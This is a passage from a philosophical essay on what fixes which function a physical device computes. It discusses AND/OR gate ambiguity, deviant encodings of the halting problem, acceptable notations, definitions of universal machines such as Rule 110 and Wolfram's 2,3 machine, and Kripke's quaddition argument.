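Dewhurst objects that requiring representation makes computation relative to an observer. Shagrir partly accepts this, but thinks it is enough if some computational properties of laptops are objective and those of brains turn out to be entirely objective. I think a more serious difficulty is that content can settle which function a device computes only if something has already settled the content. The builder of a sensor can stipulate that medium means oranges. But if medium and high are two firing rates in a frog's nerve, someone has to show that both represent the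 same thing, and this may be as hard as showing that the nerve computes OR.

### Choosing by purpose

Gualtiero Piccinini agrees with Shagrir that something outside the gate has to select the function, but denies that it must be content. On his *mechanistic account*, a computing system is a mechanism whose purpose is to process states according to a rule. An organ can have a purpose, such as the heart's purpose of pumping blood, and an artefact gets its purpose from the goals of its designers or users. Piccinini determines which rule the gate follows by looking at how it interacts with the things around it.

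Suppose the gate controls an arm, which moves when the output is high and stays still when the output is medium or low. Medium and low outputs have the same effect on the arm, so the gate computes AND, and we didn't have to ask what any state represents.

Shagrir replies that the arm can have the same ambiguity as the gate. Imagine that high produces a large movement, medium a medium movement and low none. If only a large movement counts as moving, the gate computes AND, but if any movement counts, it computes OR. The arm's effects on its surroundings may not settle which function the gate computes either. The large movement might reach apples that the medium one doesn't, but the medium one might still reach small apples.

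However, purpose can do more to settle which function the gate computes than Shagrir allows. If the arm belongs to an animal that eats whatever it grasps, and the medium movement always falls short, then medium and low are equally useless to it and belong together. If the medium movement reaches small apples, the animal gets a different meal in each of the three cases. It would then be reasonable to answer that the gate computes a function with three values, and that AND and OR are both simplifications, though neither philosopher was looking for this answer.

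In Shagrir's last example, what a device's states represent and what they are for suggest different functions. Medium and high both represent oranges, but the arm moves only on high. We would cite OR to explain how the device sorts fruit and AND to explain when the arm moves. Shagrir concludes, more tentatively than elsewhere, that content rather than purpose at least sometimes determines which function a device computes. I think the example shows only that how the device sorts fruit and when the arm moves are two questions with different answers. Shagrir also stipulates that medium represents oranges. If what a state represents depends partly on what it is for, as some theories of content hold, content and purpose could not be separated so easily.

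Piccinini's account requires an organism whose parts have purposes, or a single designer or user with a goal. Like Shagrir's account, it doesn't require a society.

### Keeping only the structure

Joe Dewhurst avoids the choice between AND and OR. On his view, as Shagrir reports it, the full table of voltages determines the computational identity of the three-range gate, with three types of digit and a processor that combines them. The gate is an AND gate or an OR gate only once somebody attributes content to its states, and that attribution is not part of its computational identity. The identity therefore doesn't depend on a user, organism or environment.

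A drawback of this view is that two calculators that run on different voltages are not computationally equivalent. Coelho Mollo's version partly solves this problem by replacing the voltages with letters, so that the gate outputs A for two As, C for two Cs and B otherwise, whatever A, B and C physically are. But a device with three stable ranges still cannot be equivalent to one with two. Coelho Mollo accepts this, since the device with three ranges can do more.

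Shagrir imagines a factory that makes sensors, all of which do their job by computing the same function. The engineers then discover that some of them have a third stable range. Most people would still regard the sensors as computationally equivalent. Scientists also explain why a circuit adds by pointing to its AND and XOR gates, and it would be strange if this weren't a computational explanation. These are good reasons to keep the ordinary way of talking, but they don't show that Dewhurst has the physics wrong. He and Shagrir agree that the physical structure alone doesn't make the gate an AND gate. They disagree about whether to call whatever else makes it one part of the computation.

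Ma and Kanai (2026) defend a related view in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* because they want to know whether consciousness could depend on computation. They separate three steps in describing a system. In the first, someone attaches labels such as 0 and 1. In the second, someone decides where the system ends, which variables to track and which interventions to consider. The third sets the level of detail, or *grain*, at which to describe the system's causal organisation.

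Ma and Kanai concede that labels are relative to an interpreter. Calling a transistor's voltage "1" is conventional, but once engineers have fixed the voltage ranges, whether that voltage switches the next transistor depends on the device. Choices of variables depend on theory, but unlike labels they can be wrong, because they lead to predictions that experiments may contradict. They say that, given those choices and a criterion for the best grain, the system's behaviour under intervention determines the grain.

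In Shagrir's gate, grouping high with low makes false predictions, as Ma and Kanai would expect. But the AND and OR groupings both make correct predictions for every input, so we can't choose between them by experimenting on the gate. Ma and Kanai mention *effective information* as one criterion. It measures how much we learn about what happens next from knowing the input settings, if we try all the settings equally often. Treating each combination of input values as a setting, I calculate about 0.99 bits for the description with three ranges and 0.81 bits for both AND and OR. By this measure, the table with three ranges, the structure that Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo start from, is the best description, and AND and OR are tied.

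Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, object that such accounts still leave an observer to pick out a system's states and boundaries, because the physical facts alone don't settle them. Ma and Kanai accept part of this objection, since they don't claim that a system determines its own variables. But the physical facts do narrow the observer's choice. For the first gate, they leave two of the three groupings.

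Neal Anderson and Piccinini make a stronger claim in their 2024 book *The Physical Signature of Computation*. They explain in *Introductory remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation* that their *robust mapping account* implies that computation is objective and determinate. Its main requirement, *physical-computational equivalence*, is that a system's physical states carry exactly as much information about the unfolding computation as the abstract states they map to.

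This excludes, for example, the mapping for Chalmers's object that records all its past inputs, because the object's physical state carries too much information about the computation. The record contains every input so far, but the label assigned to that state, such as A, may be compatible with many input histories.

The requirement also seems to exclude both two-valued readings of Shagrir's first gate. If we read it as AND, with medium and low as 0, and measure a low output, we know that both input bits were 0, because only two low inputs produce a low output. The output bit 0 alone would have left three possibilities open. The OR reading fails for a similar reason, because we know from a high output that both inputs were 1. Only the three-valued reading meets the requirement. If this is right, Anderson and Piccinini can say that the gate performs one determinate computation, but they would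 have to deny that Shagrir's circuit adds, even if people bought it to add and it never gave them a wrong sum.

For the ordinary gate, however, the AND and OR readings both meet the information requirement, because swapping 0 and 1 neither adds nor removes information. The gate's computation is determinate only if the two readings count as one computation under two names, or if something else decides between them.

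A robust mapping does not require a user. As Kersten explains, Anderson and Piccinini add usability by an agent only for what they call *strong* computational descriptions, which digital computers satisfy. They also say that a semantic or mechanistic account can incorporate theirs, so content or purpose could help settle which function a device computes where the mapping does not.

### Computing as something a user does

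Horsman and colleagues hold that the gate computes nothing until something uses it. They define physical computing as the use of a physical system to predict the outcome of an abstract process. For example, when six friends split a £50 bill with a phone, one of them turns the problem into 50/6, *encodes* it by pressing keys, lets the phone's circuits change, and *decodes* the display as a number. Without encoding and decoding, there is only a physical system changing state. The user also needs a well-tested theory of how the device behaves, because otherwise running it is an experiment on the device.

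They call whatever does the encoding and decoding a *computational entity*. It need not be human, conscious or alive, and a computer could play this role for a calculator. The clerks who once each did one small repetitive step in a large calculation were not its computational entities, because they didn't encode the problem or decode the result. If a cat walks over a keyboard and happens to type a program for solving a differential equation, the cat is not solving the equation, because it can't represent one.

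Horsman and colleagues deny that this makes computation subjective. Whether a student is encoding numbers into a calculator is a matter of fact, and observers who disagree can look for evidence. They also note that changing only the decoding can change the computation. The two-range gate therefore computes AND for a person who reads high as 1 and OR for a person who reads it as 0. If both watch the same output, the gate takes part in two computations at once, and whether each is taking place is a matter of fact.

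This view is harder to accept when someone starts a long calculation and dies before reading the result. Horsman and colleagues say that without a decoding step the machine is not computing, just as hieroglyphs communicated nothing between the loss of the language and its recovery. Yet the circuits go through the same changes whether or not anyone later reads the result, so it is strange if that reading determines whether the machine was computing. We could say instead that the machine computed the answer and nobody received it. Ma and Kanai don't try to refute the encoding view, and argue only that other conceptions of computing are available.

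Here too, one user is enough to settle which function a device computes, even if nobody else shares that user's code. Bishop and Nasuto draw on Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores's account of computation as a socially grounded practice. This account fits the gates that people buy and sell, since a manufacturer that prints "AND" on a data sheet relies on the engineers' convention about voltages. But a customer who reads high as 0 and low as 1 can use the same gate to compute OR, and its output will be correct for every input.

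## Can the choice of encoding make a function computable or a machine universal?

A gate that computes AND for one user can compute OR for another, but both functions are computable, as is every function with finitely many possible inputs. When there are infinitely many, changing the encoding seems able to make an uncomputable function computable. For example, it can reduce the halting problem to reading a single digit.

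### Even numerals for programs that halt

The *halting problem* is to determine whether any given program, with its input included, eventually halts or runs forever. No Turing machine solves it for every program. But suppose we list all programs, shorter ones first and in alphabetical order within each length. Going down the list, we assign the numerals 0, 2, 4 and so on to the programs that halt, and 1, 3, 5 and so on to those that run forever. Each program gets one numeral, and no numeral is left over. To find out whether program 7,316 halts, a machine only has to check whether the numeral's last digit is even.

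The uncomputable work has moved into assigning numerals to programs. To find a program's numeral, one must first find out whether the program halts, and no mechanical procedure can do that for every program. The man with the chess-playing wall also needed the answer before he could translate the question, but he could have used a chess program to find it.

We also can't compute the program for every numeral, though we can arrange the encoding so that this is possible for the even ones. We could run all the programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and assign the even numerals in the order in which programs halt. Anyone could then find program 7,316 by waiting for the 3,659th program to halt. This method fails for the odd numerals, which belong to programs that never halt, because a program that is still running might halt later. If we could decode both even and odd numerals, we could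 find any program's numeral by decoding 0, 1, 2 and so on until that program turned up, and checking whether that numeral is even would solve the halting problem.

*Deviant Encodings* (Copeland and Proudfoot, 2003) describes several related tricks, some of which change how we read a machine's input and others how we read its output. For example, suppose a machine leaves the *n* strokes on its tape unchanged. If we read *n* strokes as *n* when they are the input but as *f*(*n*) when they are the output, the machine "computes" *f*. This works for any one-to-one pairing *f* of the whole numbers with themselves, computable or not. *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability* (Rescorla, 2007) excludes such cases by requiring each string to mean the same thing as an input and as an output. The halting numerals can meet this requirement, because we can also use them as an unusual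 notation for whole numbers, in which each numeral stands for its program's place in the list.

Relabelling still cannot change how many inputs share an output, just as it cannot change the three-to-one split in the outputs of an AND gate. One function might have groups of two, five and eleven inputs that share an output, and another might have groups of other sizes. There are more possible sets of group sizes than there are Turing machines, so some functions are uncomputable under any notation.

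### Functions that are computable in every notation

In 1982 the philosopher Stewart Shapiro asked which ways of writing numbers are acceptable for computing. He pointed out that clerks and machines handle marks, not numbers, so a machine computes a function on numbers only through a *notation*, which pairs strings of symbols with numbers. One way to avoid choosing a notation would be to count a function as computable only if it is computable in every notation.

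Shapiro proved that hardly any functions are computable in every notation. *Generalization of Shapiro's theorem to higher arities and noninjective notations* (Kalociński and Wrocławski, 2022) states his theorem for notations in which every number has exactly one name. A function of one number is computable in all such notations only if it is almost constant or almost the identity. An almost constant function gives the same output for all but finitely many inputs, and an almost identity function returns all but finitely many inputs unchanged. Similarly, a machine can recognise the members of a set of numbers in every such notation only if the set has finitely many members or leaves out finitely many numbers.

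These cases remain computable under any encoding. To recognise the set containing just 3 and 8, for example, a machine needs only a list of two numerals, whatever those numerals look like. The set of even numbers does not remain computable under every encoding, because we can use the halting trick in reverse. We name the numbers so that the *n*th numeral stands for an even number if the *n*th program halts, and for an odd number if it doesn't. Telling even numbers from odd ones then requires solving the halting problem.

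Adding one to a number is neither almost constant nor almost the identity, so in some notations no machine can do it. No machine can add in those notations either, since a machine that could add any two numbers could add one to any number.

If we allow two inputs, a few more functions are computable in every notation with one name per number. Kalociński and Wrocławski give the example of a function that, much like AND, outputs 0 if either input is 0, and 1 otherwise. A machine can compute it in any such notation because it only has to recognise the numeral for zero. But if a number can have several names, a machine may be unable to recognise all the names for zero. Kalociński and Wrocławski prove that in that case the only functions computable in every notation are constant functions, functions that return one of their inputs, and the empty function, which never gives an output.

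So addition would not count as computable if a function had to be computable in every notation, and the halting problem would count if one notation were enough. A useful definition therefore has to allow only some notations.

### Counting as a test of notations

Shapiro proposed that a notation is acceptable if a machine can compute the *successor* function in it, which means turning the numeral for any number into the numeral for the next one. Strokes, decimal numerals, binary numerals and Roman numerals are all acceptable. Shapiro also proved that the same functions are computable in every acceptable notation. *Relatively Acceptable Notation* (Bazhenov and Kalociński 2022) restates this result and proves it with newer methods.

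This is because we can translate between the notations by counting. To turn an unfamiliar numeral into strokes, we start from the numeral for zero, which we can build into the machine, and apply the successor procedure repeatedly, adding a stroke each time, until the unfamiliar numeral appears. It must appear eventually, because every number has a numeral and we pass through them all in order. To translate strokes back, we start from zero again and apply the procedure once per stroke. To compute a function in the unfamiliar notation, we translate the input into strokes, run an ordinary machine for that function, and translate the output back.

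The halting numerals fail this test. If a machine could turn each one into the numeral for the next number, it could count up to the *n*th program's place in the list, read the last digit of the numeral there, and determine whether that program halts.

Being able to tell which of two numerals stands for the larger number is not enough, because it does not guarantee being able to find the next numeral. Bazhenov and Kalociński point this out in response to the philosopher Paul Benacerraf, who once suggested that the two abilities go together. For example, the numerals could start as a row of markers, one for each program. We run all the programs side by side, and whenever one halts, we insert a new numeral between its marker and the next marker. The markers and the inserted numerals together name the whole numbers from left to right. We can compare any two of them by waiting until both are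 in the row, since their order never changes afterwards. But to find the numeral straight after the marker for program 40, we would have to know whether program 40 will ever halt.

### Is the test circular?

Many logicians believe that Turing's definition covers the right functions and that his account of the clerk also explains what it means to compute something. Rescorla agrees that the definition covers the right functions but denies that it explains what computing a function on numbers means.

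Turing's restrictions on the clerk concern only marks on paper. A clerk who reads the last digit of a halting numeral obeys all of them, so if obeying them were enough to compute a function on numbers, this clerk would be computing an uncomputable function.

Rescorla's remedy is to require the notation itself to be computable, meaning that a mechanical procedure can determine which number each symbol stands for. This rules out the halting numerals, but the explanation of "computable" then contains the word "computable". We could avoid the circle by picking one notation, such as strokes. But people have also computed in Roman numerals and in the Babylonians' base 60, and Rescorla sees no reason to make any one notation part of what computing means.

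Rescorla argues that Shapiro's test works only when each number has one name, though he concedes that it comes closer than the alternatives. The test seems to avoid the problem because it requires only that a machine can turn one string into another. A simplified version of Rescorla's counterexample uses pairs. Given an infinite set of numbers that includes 0 and whose members no machine can recognise, "4;7" means the fourth member of that set, counting upwards, plus 7. Finding the next number is easy, since "4;8" comes after "4;7". But no machine can work out in general which numbers these pairs stand for, so the notation is useless even though it passes the test.

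We could weaken this counterexample by also requiring that a machine be able to tell whether two numerals stand for the same number. Translation by counting would then work again, because the machine could count up from zero until it reached a numeral for the same number as the one it was given. The extra requirement is also only about strings. But Rescorla's deeper complaint would remain, which is that we approve of such tests only because they pick out the notations we can read mechanically, so readability is the more basic idea.

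Copeland and Proudfoot (2010), in *Deviant encodings and Turing's analysis of computability*, defended Turing against the charge of circularity by proposing what they call Turing's Notational Thesis, according to which a clerk who writes numbers in strokes can do the equivalent of any numerical calculation that a human clerk can do. The thesis is stated in terms of clerks and strokes, without reference to computable notations. A clerk who reads the last digits of halting numerals is not a counterexample, because a clerk who uses strokes can also tell odd from even. Neither clerk can reliably tell from a program's text whether it halts.

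Rescorla replied in 2012 that strokes are useless for large numbers, and that someone might know how to use one notation without knowing another. Shapiro, Snyder and Samuels (2022), in *Computability, Notation, and de re Knowledge of Numbers*, agree that nobody would work out 52<sup>4</sup> in strokes, which would take 7,311,616 of them. But they think this is irrelevant to what is computable in principle, since computability theory already ignores limits on tape and time. For example, the Ackermann function counts as computable although, as far as anyone can tell, the universe doesn't contain enough material to write down its value for the inputs 5 and 5.

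Shapiro, Snyder and Samuels also explain what is special about strokes, using Saul Kripke's idea of a *buck-stopper*, a term that leaves no room for the question "But how much is that?". For most people, "24" is a buck-stopper and a row of 24 strokes is not. For an idealised clerk who never tires or loses count, any row of strokes would be a buck-stopper, because the row itself shows how many there are. The halting numerals would not be buck-stoppers, because even this clerk could always sensibly ask which program number 7,316 is.

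Another of Rescorla's arguments bears more directly on convention. He says it would be absurd to call a notation acceptable just because a machine can translate it into the halting numerals, but he asks why this is more absurd than using strokes as the standard. We can imagine people who grew up with the halting numerals, can translate them into various local dialects, and find our notation as unusable as we find theirs.

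These people would have trouble counting sheep, because they would need to say the numerals in order and no procedure would give them the next numeral every time. They could recite "0, 1, 2, 3" instead, but then their numerals would in practice stand for the same numbers as ours, and they would no longer be using the halting notation. So they could not make the notation work by agreeing to use it. Whether a notation passes Shapiro's test does not depend on what anyone wants, although someone with no interest in counting would have less reason to care about the test.

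### Real numbers

The familiar notations for whole numbers all make the same functions computable, but this is not true of notations for real numbers. Some real numbers, such as π, have endless decimal expansions. A machine can only produce better and better approximations to such a number, and there are several reasonable ways to do this.

Suppose a machine receives two numbers one decimal digit at a time and has to print the digits of their sum. Shapiro, Snyder and Samuels consider two numbers that begin 0.333 and 2.666. If the 3s and 6s continue forever, the sum is exactly 3. If the second number continues with 6s but the next digit of the first is 4, the sum is more than 3, and if that digit is 2, the sum is less than 3. As long as the 3s and 6s continue, a later digit could still put the sum above or below 3, so the machine can never safely print the first digit of the answer. Addition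 is therefore not computable in this notation.

The problem disappears if the machine may use fractions that come within a known distance of the target, such as a tenth, then a hundredth, then a thousandth. To add two numbers, it adds their fractions, and the error in the result is at most the sum of the two errors. The same individual numbers are computable whether they are written as digits or as such fractions, but addition is computable only with the fractions.

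Other conventions differ even on which single numbers are computable. Let *H* be the sum of 1/2<sup>*n*</sup> over every *n* such that the *n*th program halts, counting from 1. If we run all the programs side by side and add 1/2<sup>*n*</sup> when the *n*th program halts, the running totals approach *H* from below. No machine can produce a series that approaches *H* from above. If one could, we could use the two series to bound *H* ever more tightly, work out its binary digits, and read off which programs halt.

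So if a machine may represent a real number by a sequence of lower bounds, the function that always outputs *H* is computable. If it must use upper bounds, that function is uncomputable, but the one that always outputs 1 − *H* is computable. Neither convention is a cheat like the halting numerals, because the machine computes the bounds itself and nobody has to know the answer in advance.

How we want to use the numbers can give us a reason to prefer one convention. An engineer checking that a beam will carry at least a certain load may need only lower bounds. Lower bounds are not enough for someone who wants to subtract, because lower bounds for a number give only upper bounds for its negative. These reasons depend on a person's interests and would apply equally to someone working alone. Once we have chosen a convention, it is a mathematical fact which functions are computable under it.

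### Davis's definition of a universal machine

To make a universal machine imitate another machine, someone has to translate the other machine's program and input into a starting tape. The translator can cheat by writing the answer on the tape. Consider a machine that stops at once if the first square of its tape contains 1, and otherwise moves right forever. If the translator writes 1 for every program that halts and 0 for every program that doesn't, this machine stops exactly when the original program would. Nobody would call it universal, but explaining why requires a definition.

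Claude Shannon and John McCarthy raised this problem in the 1950s, and the logician Martin Davis answered it in two papers that he wrote in 1956 and 1957. Davis (2007) listed both papers in *The definition of universal Turing machine* when the matter came up on a mailing list.

Davis called a machine universal if the set of finite starting positions from which it eventually halts is *complete*. A starting position consists of what is on the tape, where the head is and the machine's internal state. The set is complete if, for every kind of question where a successful search can establish a "yes", such as whether a given program ever halts, a computable rule turns each question of that kind into a starting position from which the machine halts if and only if the answer is yes.

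The translator may therefore do anything that a Turing machine can do, as long as the translation always finishes. Such a translator cannot solve the halting problem, so if a machine passes Davis's test, no algorithm can decide from every starting position whether it will stop. The machine that reads only its first square fails the test. If it passed, we could solve the halting problem by translating a program and checking the first square to see whether the machine will stop.

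The definition mentions only halting, but it also covers outputs. To find a program's output, we can ask in separate runs whether the output is 0, whether it is 1, and so on, and wait for one of the runs to halt.

However, the translator may still do much of the computation. It could run each program for a billion steps and pass only the unfinished ones to the machine. If the question were whether 391 is prime, it could find the answer itself and pick a starting position to match. A machine can therefore be universal in Davis's sense even if the translator does all the arithmetic that anyone wants done. To prevent this, we would need a further limit, such as one on the translator's time, and choosing it raises the same difficulties as it did for the wall.

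### Rule 110 and its repeating background

Davis's definition assumes that the tape is blank apart from a finite stretch. Some of the simplest systems that people call universal need infinitely many non-blank cells.

Rule 110 is a *cellular automaton*, a row of cells that all update at the same time according to a fixed rule. Each cell contains 0 or 1. A 1 becomes 0 only if both its neighbours are 1, and a 0 becomes 1 only if its right-hand neighbour is 1. In 2004, Matthew Cook published a proof that this rule is enough for universal computation.

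Cook's proof makes Rule 110 imitate a *cyclic tag system*, which consists of a string of bits and a list of words. At each step, the system removes the first bit of the string. If the bit was 1, it adds the current word to the end of the string; if 0, it adds nothing. It then moves to the next word on the list, going back to the start of the list after the last word. For example, if the string is 10 and the current word is 01, the system removes the 1 and adds 01, which leaves 001. Cook showed that cyclic tag systems can imitate any Turing machine.

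In Rule 110, some patterns travel along the row and change when they collide. Cook represented the string with patterns in the middle of the row. Patterns arriving from the right supply the words, and others arriving from the left act as a kind of clock. The collisions use up these patterns, so new copies must keep arriving. The starting row therefore needs one block of cells that repeats forever to the left and another that repeats forever to the right.

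The translator only has to write down a finite middle section and two finite blocks, and can do so without knowing whether the program will halt, so the infinite background doesn't provide an infinite amount of help. We can find out what is in a distant cell by counting how far into the block it falls. A blank tape is also a repeating background, with a block one square long, so it would be odd to say that repetition itself does the computing.

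However, Cook's proof relies on a repeating background, so it does not show that Rule 110 is universal when the row contains only 0s outside a finite stretch. Researchers often call a machine that needs a repeating background *weakly universal*. The term distinguishes the two kinds of universality but does not settle which should be called simply "universal".

### The dispute over the 2,3 machine

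In 2002 Stephen Wolfram suggested that a particular Turing machine with two states and three symbols might be universal, and in 2007 he offered a prize for a proof either way. Alex Smith, a student at the University of Birmingham, won it that October with a proof that the machine is universal. The proof required a starting tape that was infinite and did not repeat.

Smith first showed how to write a finite stretch of tape that makes the machine imitate a cyclic tag system for any chosen number of steps, though more steps need a different and longer stretch. He then joined stretches for longer and longer runs into one infinite tape. If one run ended without finishing the computation, the machine would go on to the next. He argued that the process for writing this tape was not itself universal, so the universality must come from the machine.

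Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected that similar reasoning would make a *linear bounded automaton* universal. Such an automaton is a Turing machine that cannot leave the part of the tape holding its input. It is not universal, because like a computer with a fixed amount of memory, it must eventually stop or repeat itself, so we can always find out whether it halts. Yet a long enough input gives it room to imitate any chosen number of steps of another machine. Smith replied that someone would have to restart such an automaton for each longer run, while his machine continued without help.

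This reply answers Pratt's comparison, because a person who keeps supplying larger inputs is part of the computation. But it leaves open what a translator may write on an infinite tape. If anything were allowed, the translator could write 1 on the *n*th square if the *n*th program halts and 0 if it doesn't, and a machine could solve the halting problem by reading the square for a given program.

It is not enough to require that a machine be able to compute the content of each square. Suppose that, for a given program, the translator writes 1 on the *n*th square if the program halts within *n* steps, and 0 otherwise. The translator can fill in the *n*th square by running the program for *n* steps. A machine that only moves right until it meets a 1 will then halt exactly when the program halts. It would count as universal, although the translator did all the computing when it wrote the tape.

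Smith's condition that the writing process not be universal excludes this tape, because the process that writes it can run any program. But two parts that are not universal can together form a universal system. For example, a machine whose only unlimited memory is a single stack, from which it can remove only the top item, is not universal, but a machine with two such stacks is. Smith therefore also has to show that the universality does not come from combining the writing process with the machine.

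The table shows whether each machine counts as universal, depending on what the translator may write. "Not shown" means that Cook's or Smith's proof does not cover the case.

| Starting tape or row | Rule 110 | 2,3 machine | Machine that walks right until it meets a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite stretch, otherwise blank | Not shown | Not shown | Not universal |
| Finite stretch with repeating blocks on either side | Universal | Not shown | Not universal |
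| Any infinite tape whose squares a machine can fill in | Universal | Universal | Universal |

The last row is too permissive, because it admits the walking machine. The middle row gives the strictest rule we can justify solely on the ground that the translator must not do the machine's work. The translator must follow a single procedure, fixed in advance, that always finishes and produces a finite text. That text may specify blocks to repeat along the rest of the tape, but nothing else may fill it, and nobody may intervene once the machine has started. The sign that the computation has finished must also be fixed in advance and easy to check, since otherwise whoever reads the result could do the machine's work. Requiring a blank tape would be stricter still, but it would need another justification, such as a wish to compare machines on equal terms.

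Even this rule leaves open how much time the translator may take, and whether some tapes that don't repeat, perhaps including Smith's, are harmless enough to allow. Researchers looking for the smallest universal machine need to settle such questions the same way to compare their results. More than one answer would work, so their choice could well be a convention in Lewis's sense. But they could not settle by agreement whether the walking machine is universal on a blank tape, unless they changed what they meant by "universal".

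## Which infinite function does a finite and fallible machine compute?

Once we have chosen a notation, we know which number each numeral stands for, but we may still not know which function a machine computes on those numbers. Schweizer's pocket calculator accepts numbers of up to six digits and gives the right sum for all of them. It therefore matches addition, but it also matches infinitely many other functions that differ from addition only for longer numbers. Saul Kripke argued that the same is true of people, however much we know about their minds.

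### Kripke's sceptic

Kripke presented the argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He took it from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings but offered it only as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke" (*Kripke's Wittgenstein*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. (Everyone has some such limit, and 57 is just an example.) When asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quaddition*, which gives the same result as addition if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit both functions. If she meant quaddition, she should have answered 5 to keep using the word in the same way.

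Kripke calls this suggestion wild and doesn't expect anyone to believe it, but he wants to know what makes it false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic allows the woman a perfect memory and access to every fact about her mind and behaviour. If she still can't find a fact that makes it true that she meant addition yesterday rather than quaddition, no such fact exists. It follows that nothing makes it true that she means addition today either.

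She might reply that she learned a method, not a list of answers. Kripke gives the example of counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. But the sceptic can suggest that by "count" she meant *quount*. To quount a heap is to count it, unless someone made it by joining two heaps of which one had 57 marbles or more, in which case the answer is 5. If she explains "count" in other words, the sceptic can reinterpret those too. Kripke thinks mental images and feelings don't help either, because they don't determine what she should do in a new case.

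Kripke says an answer to the sceptic must pick out addition and must also show why the woman is justified in saying 125. Reiland (2024) argues in *Rule-Following II* that the second requirement applies to the intentional use of words but not to every state that represents something. It doesn't seem to apply to calculators, since nobody expects a calculator to have reasons. The sceptic should therefore be easier to answer about machines than about people.

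### Why Kripke thought machines don't help

The woman could build a machine that adds and say that she meant whatever function it computes. *Wittgenstein's Conventionalism and Its Kripke Interpretation* (DeLancey) summarises Kripke's reply that a machine is finite, so the same problem arises again, and that it can break. Kripke developed these points in a long footnote and in a 1984 lecture, which *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) explains from a transcript. The lecture attacked *functionalism*, the theory that something is a mental state because of its causal role, much as a step in a program can be the same step on different hardware.

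Kripke spent much of the lecture on finite-state machines, explaining that they can add but not multiply. Such a machine can add two numbers of any length, whereas the 8-bit adder runs out of room. It receives the numbers one column at a time, starting from the right, and writes one digit of the answer for each column. Two states are enough because it only has to remember whether to carry a 1.

No such machine, however, can multiply numbers of every length. Suppose it has a hundred states and has to multiply a 1 followed by a thousand zeros by itself. The answer is a 1 followed by two thousand zeros, so after reading the last digits, the machine must still write 999 zeros and then the 1. With only a hundred states, it must return to an earlier state while writing those zeros. Because it receives no new digits, it then repeats what it did before, so it keeps writing zeros and never writes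 the 1. A machine with more states would fail in the same way on longer numbers.

We could instead regard a calculator as an imperfect copy of a Turing machine. Kripke thought a Turing machine would be better called a "Turing program", because it is abstract, whereas any physical version has limited storage, sometimes goes wrong and eventually stops working. Burgess defines *nultiplication* as the function that gives the product of two numbers if both are below *N* and zero otherwise, where *N* is greater than the number of particles in the visible universe. No calculator will ever give an answer that fits multiplication but not nultiplication.

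As with the adder hit by a cosmic ray, physics doesn't determine which of the calculator's outputs are malfunctions. At most, it can determine whether a device is malfunctioning *considered as* running a particular program. This is Kripke's response to the claim that the calculator would have given the product for larger numbers too if nothing had gone wrong, and Burgess considers it the most important point in the lecture. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, adds that a machine with a stuck gear might be doing exactly what some eccentric program requires, and that under the same program a gear that turned freely would be a fault.

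The program can be an ordinary one. Suppose someone cuts the wires that carry bits between columns in the 8-bit adder, so that every column always receives a carry of 0. Given 3 and 1, the circuit now outputs 2. It computes XOR on each column separately, an operation that programmers often use to encrypt messages. A shopkeeper would say that the adder is broken, but a cryptographer might say that the circuit works correctly.

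We rarely notice this problem because we usually know who built a machine and what they wanted it to do. Kripke contrasts such a machine with an object that fell from the sky. But the designer's intention picks out addition only if the designer meant addition and not quaddition, and the sceptic raised that same question about the woman. So if nothing settles what people mean, what their calculators compute is unsettled too.

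Brains have no human designer. Feser reports an argument from Jeff Buechner's *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011) that natural selection cannot take the designer's place, because for any program it might have given us, another would have had the same survival value. If an animal's ancestors never dealt with more than a thousand things, a disposition to add rather than quadd beyond a thousand could not have helped any of them. This limits Piccinini's appeal to purpose. Purpose may decide between AND and OR for a gate whose output has consequences, but it is harder to see how it could decide between functions whose differences have never had any.

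How often a device departs from a given program is a matter of fact, so Kripke's argument doesn't imply that a device computes whatever we like. The 8-bit adder, for example, never departs from addition modulo 256 but often departs from ordinary addition. When several programs fit a device equally well, however, we can't use fit to choose between them.

### More memory and no wear

Many people would still say that a calculator adds because it would give the right sum for any two numbers if it had enough memory and never wore out. Philosophers have made similar claims about people. Simon Blackburn pointed out that even a glass has dispositions that concern situations it will never be in. It would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Perhaps the woman is likewise disposed to give the sum of numbers too large for her ever to consider.

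Paul Boghossian replied in 2015 that the two cases are different. We can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri without changing the glass. But the woman might need a brain the size of the universe to answer questions about enormous numbers, and what she would do with such a brain tells us little about her present dispositions. With a brain that size, she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, but that doesn't mean she has the potential to be world champion.

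The same worry applies to extra memory, since one larger version of the 8-bit adder keeps the ninth bit and another discards it. If we take the version that keeps it to show what the original would do with more memory, we have already decided that the original computes addition. Buechner similarly argues that we have to know which program a machine was running before we can say what it would have answered if it hadn't malfunctioned.

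Jared Warren (2020) tried to describe the right conditions without mentioning addition. On his view, the woman means addition if in almost all normal situations she gives the sum, and would give it again if she checked. A situation is normal if nothing, such as drunkenness or exhaustion, is interfering with her general ability to think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that she could meet this description and still mean some function like quaddition, which she keeps getting wrong. It argues that Warren could rule this out only by adding that she means addition.

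This objection seems unfair to Warren. He proposes that what she means *is* what she stably answers under normal conditions, so he would deny that she could mean quaddition while regularly giving sums. It would be fairer to ask why those conditions matter more than others. Reiland credits this second objection to Guardo, who asks what justifies basing meaning on the dispositions that don't involve mistakes when people are also disposed to make mistakes.

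The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Smith, who always forgets to carry and says that 19 + 19 is 28. If she still does this when she is sober and rested, and when she checks her answer, Warren's account seems to imply that she means addition without carrying and has answered correctly. We would normally say that she means addition and is bad at it. It was similarly unclear whether to call the circuit with the cut wires a broken adder or a working device of another kind.

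### Building long sums from short ones

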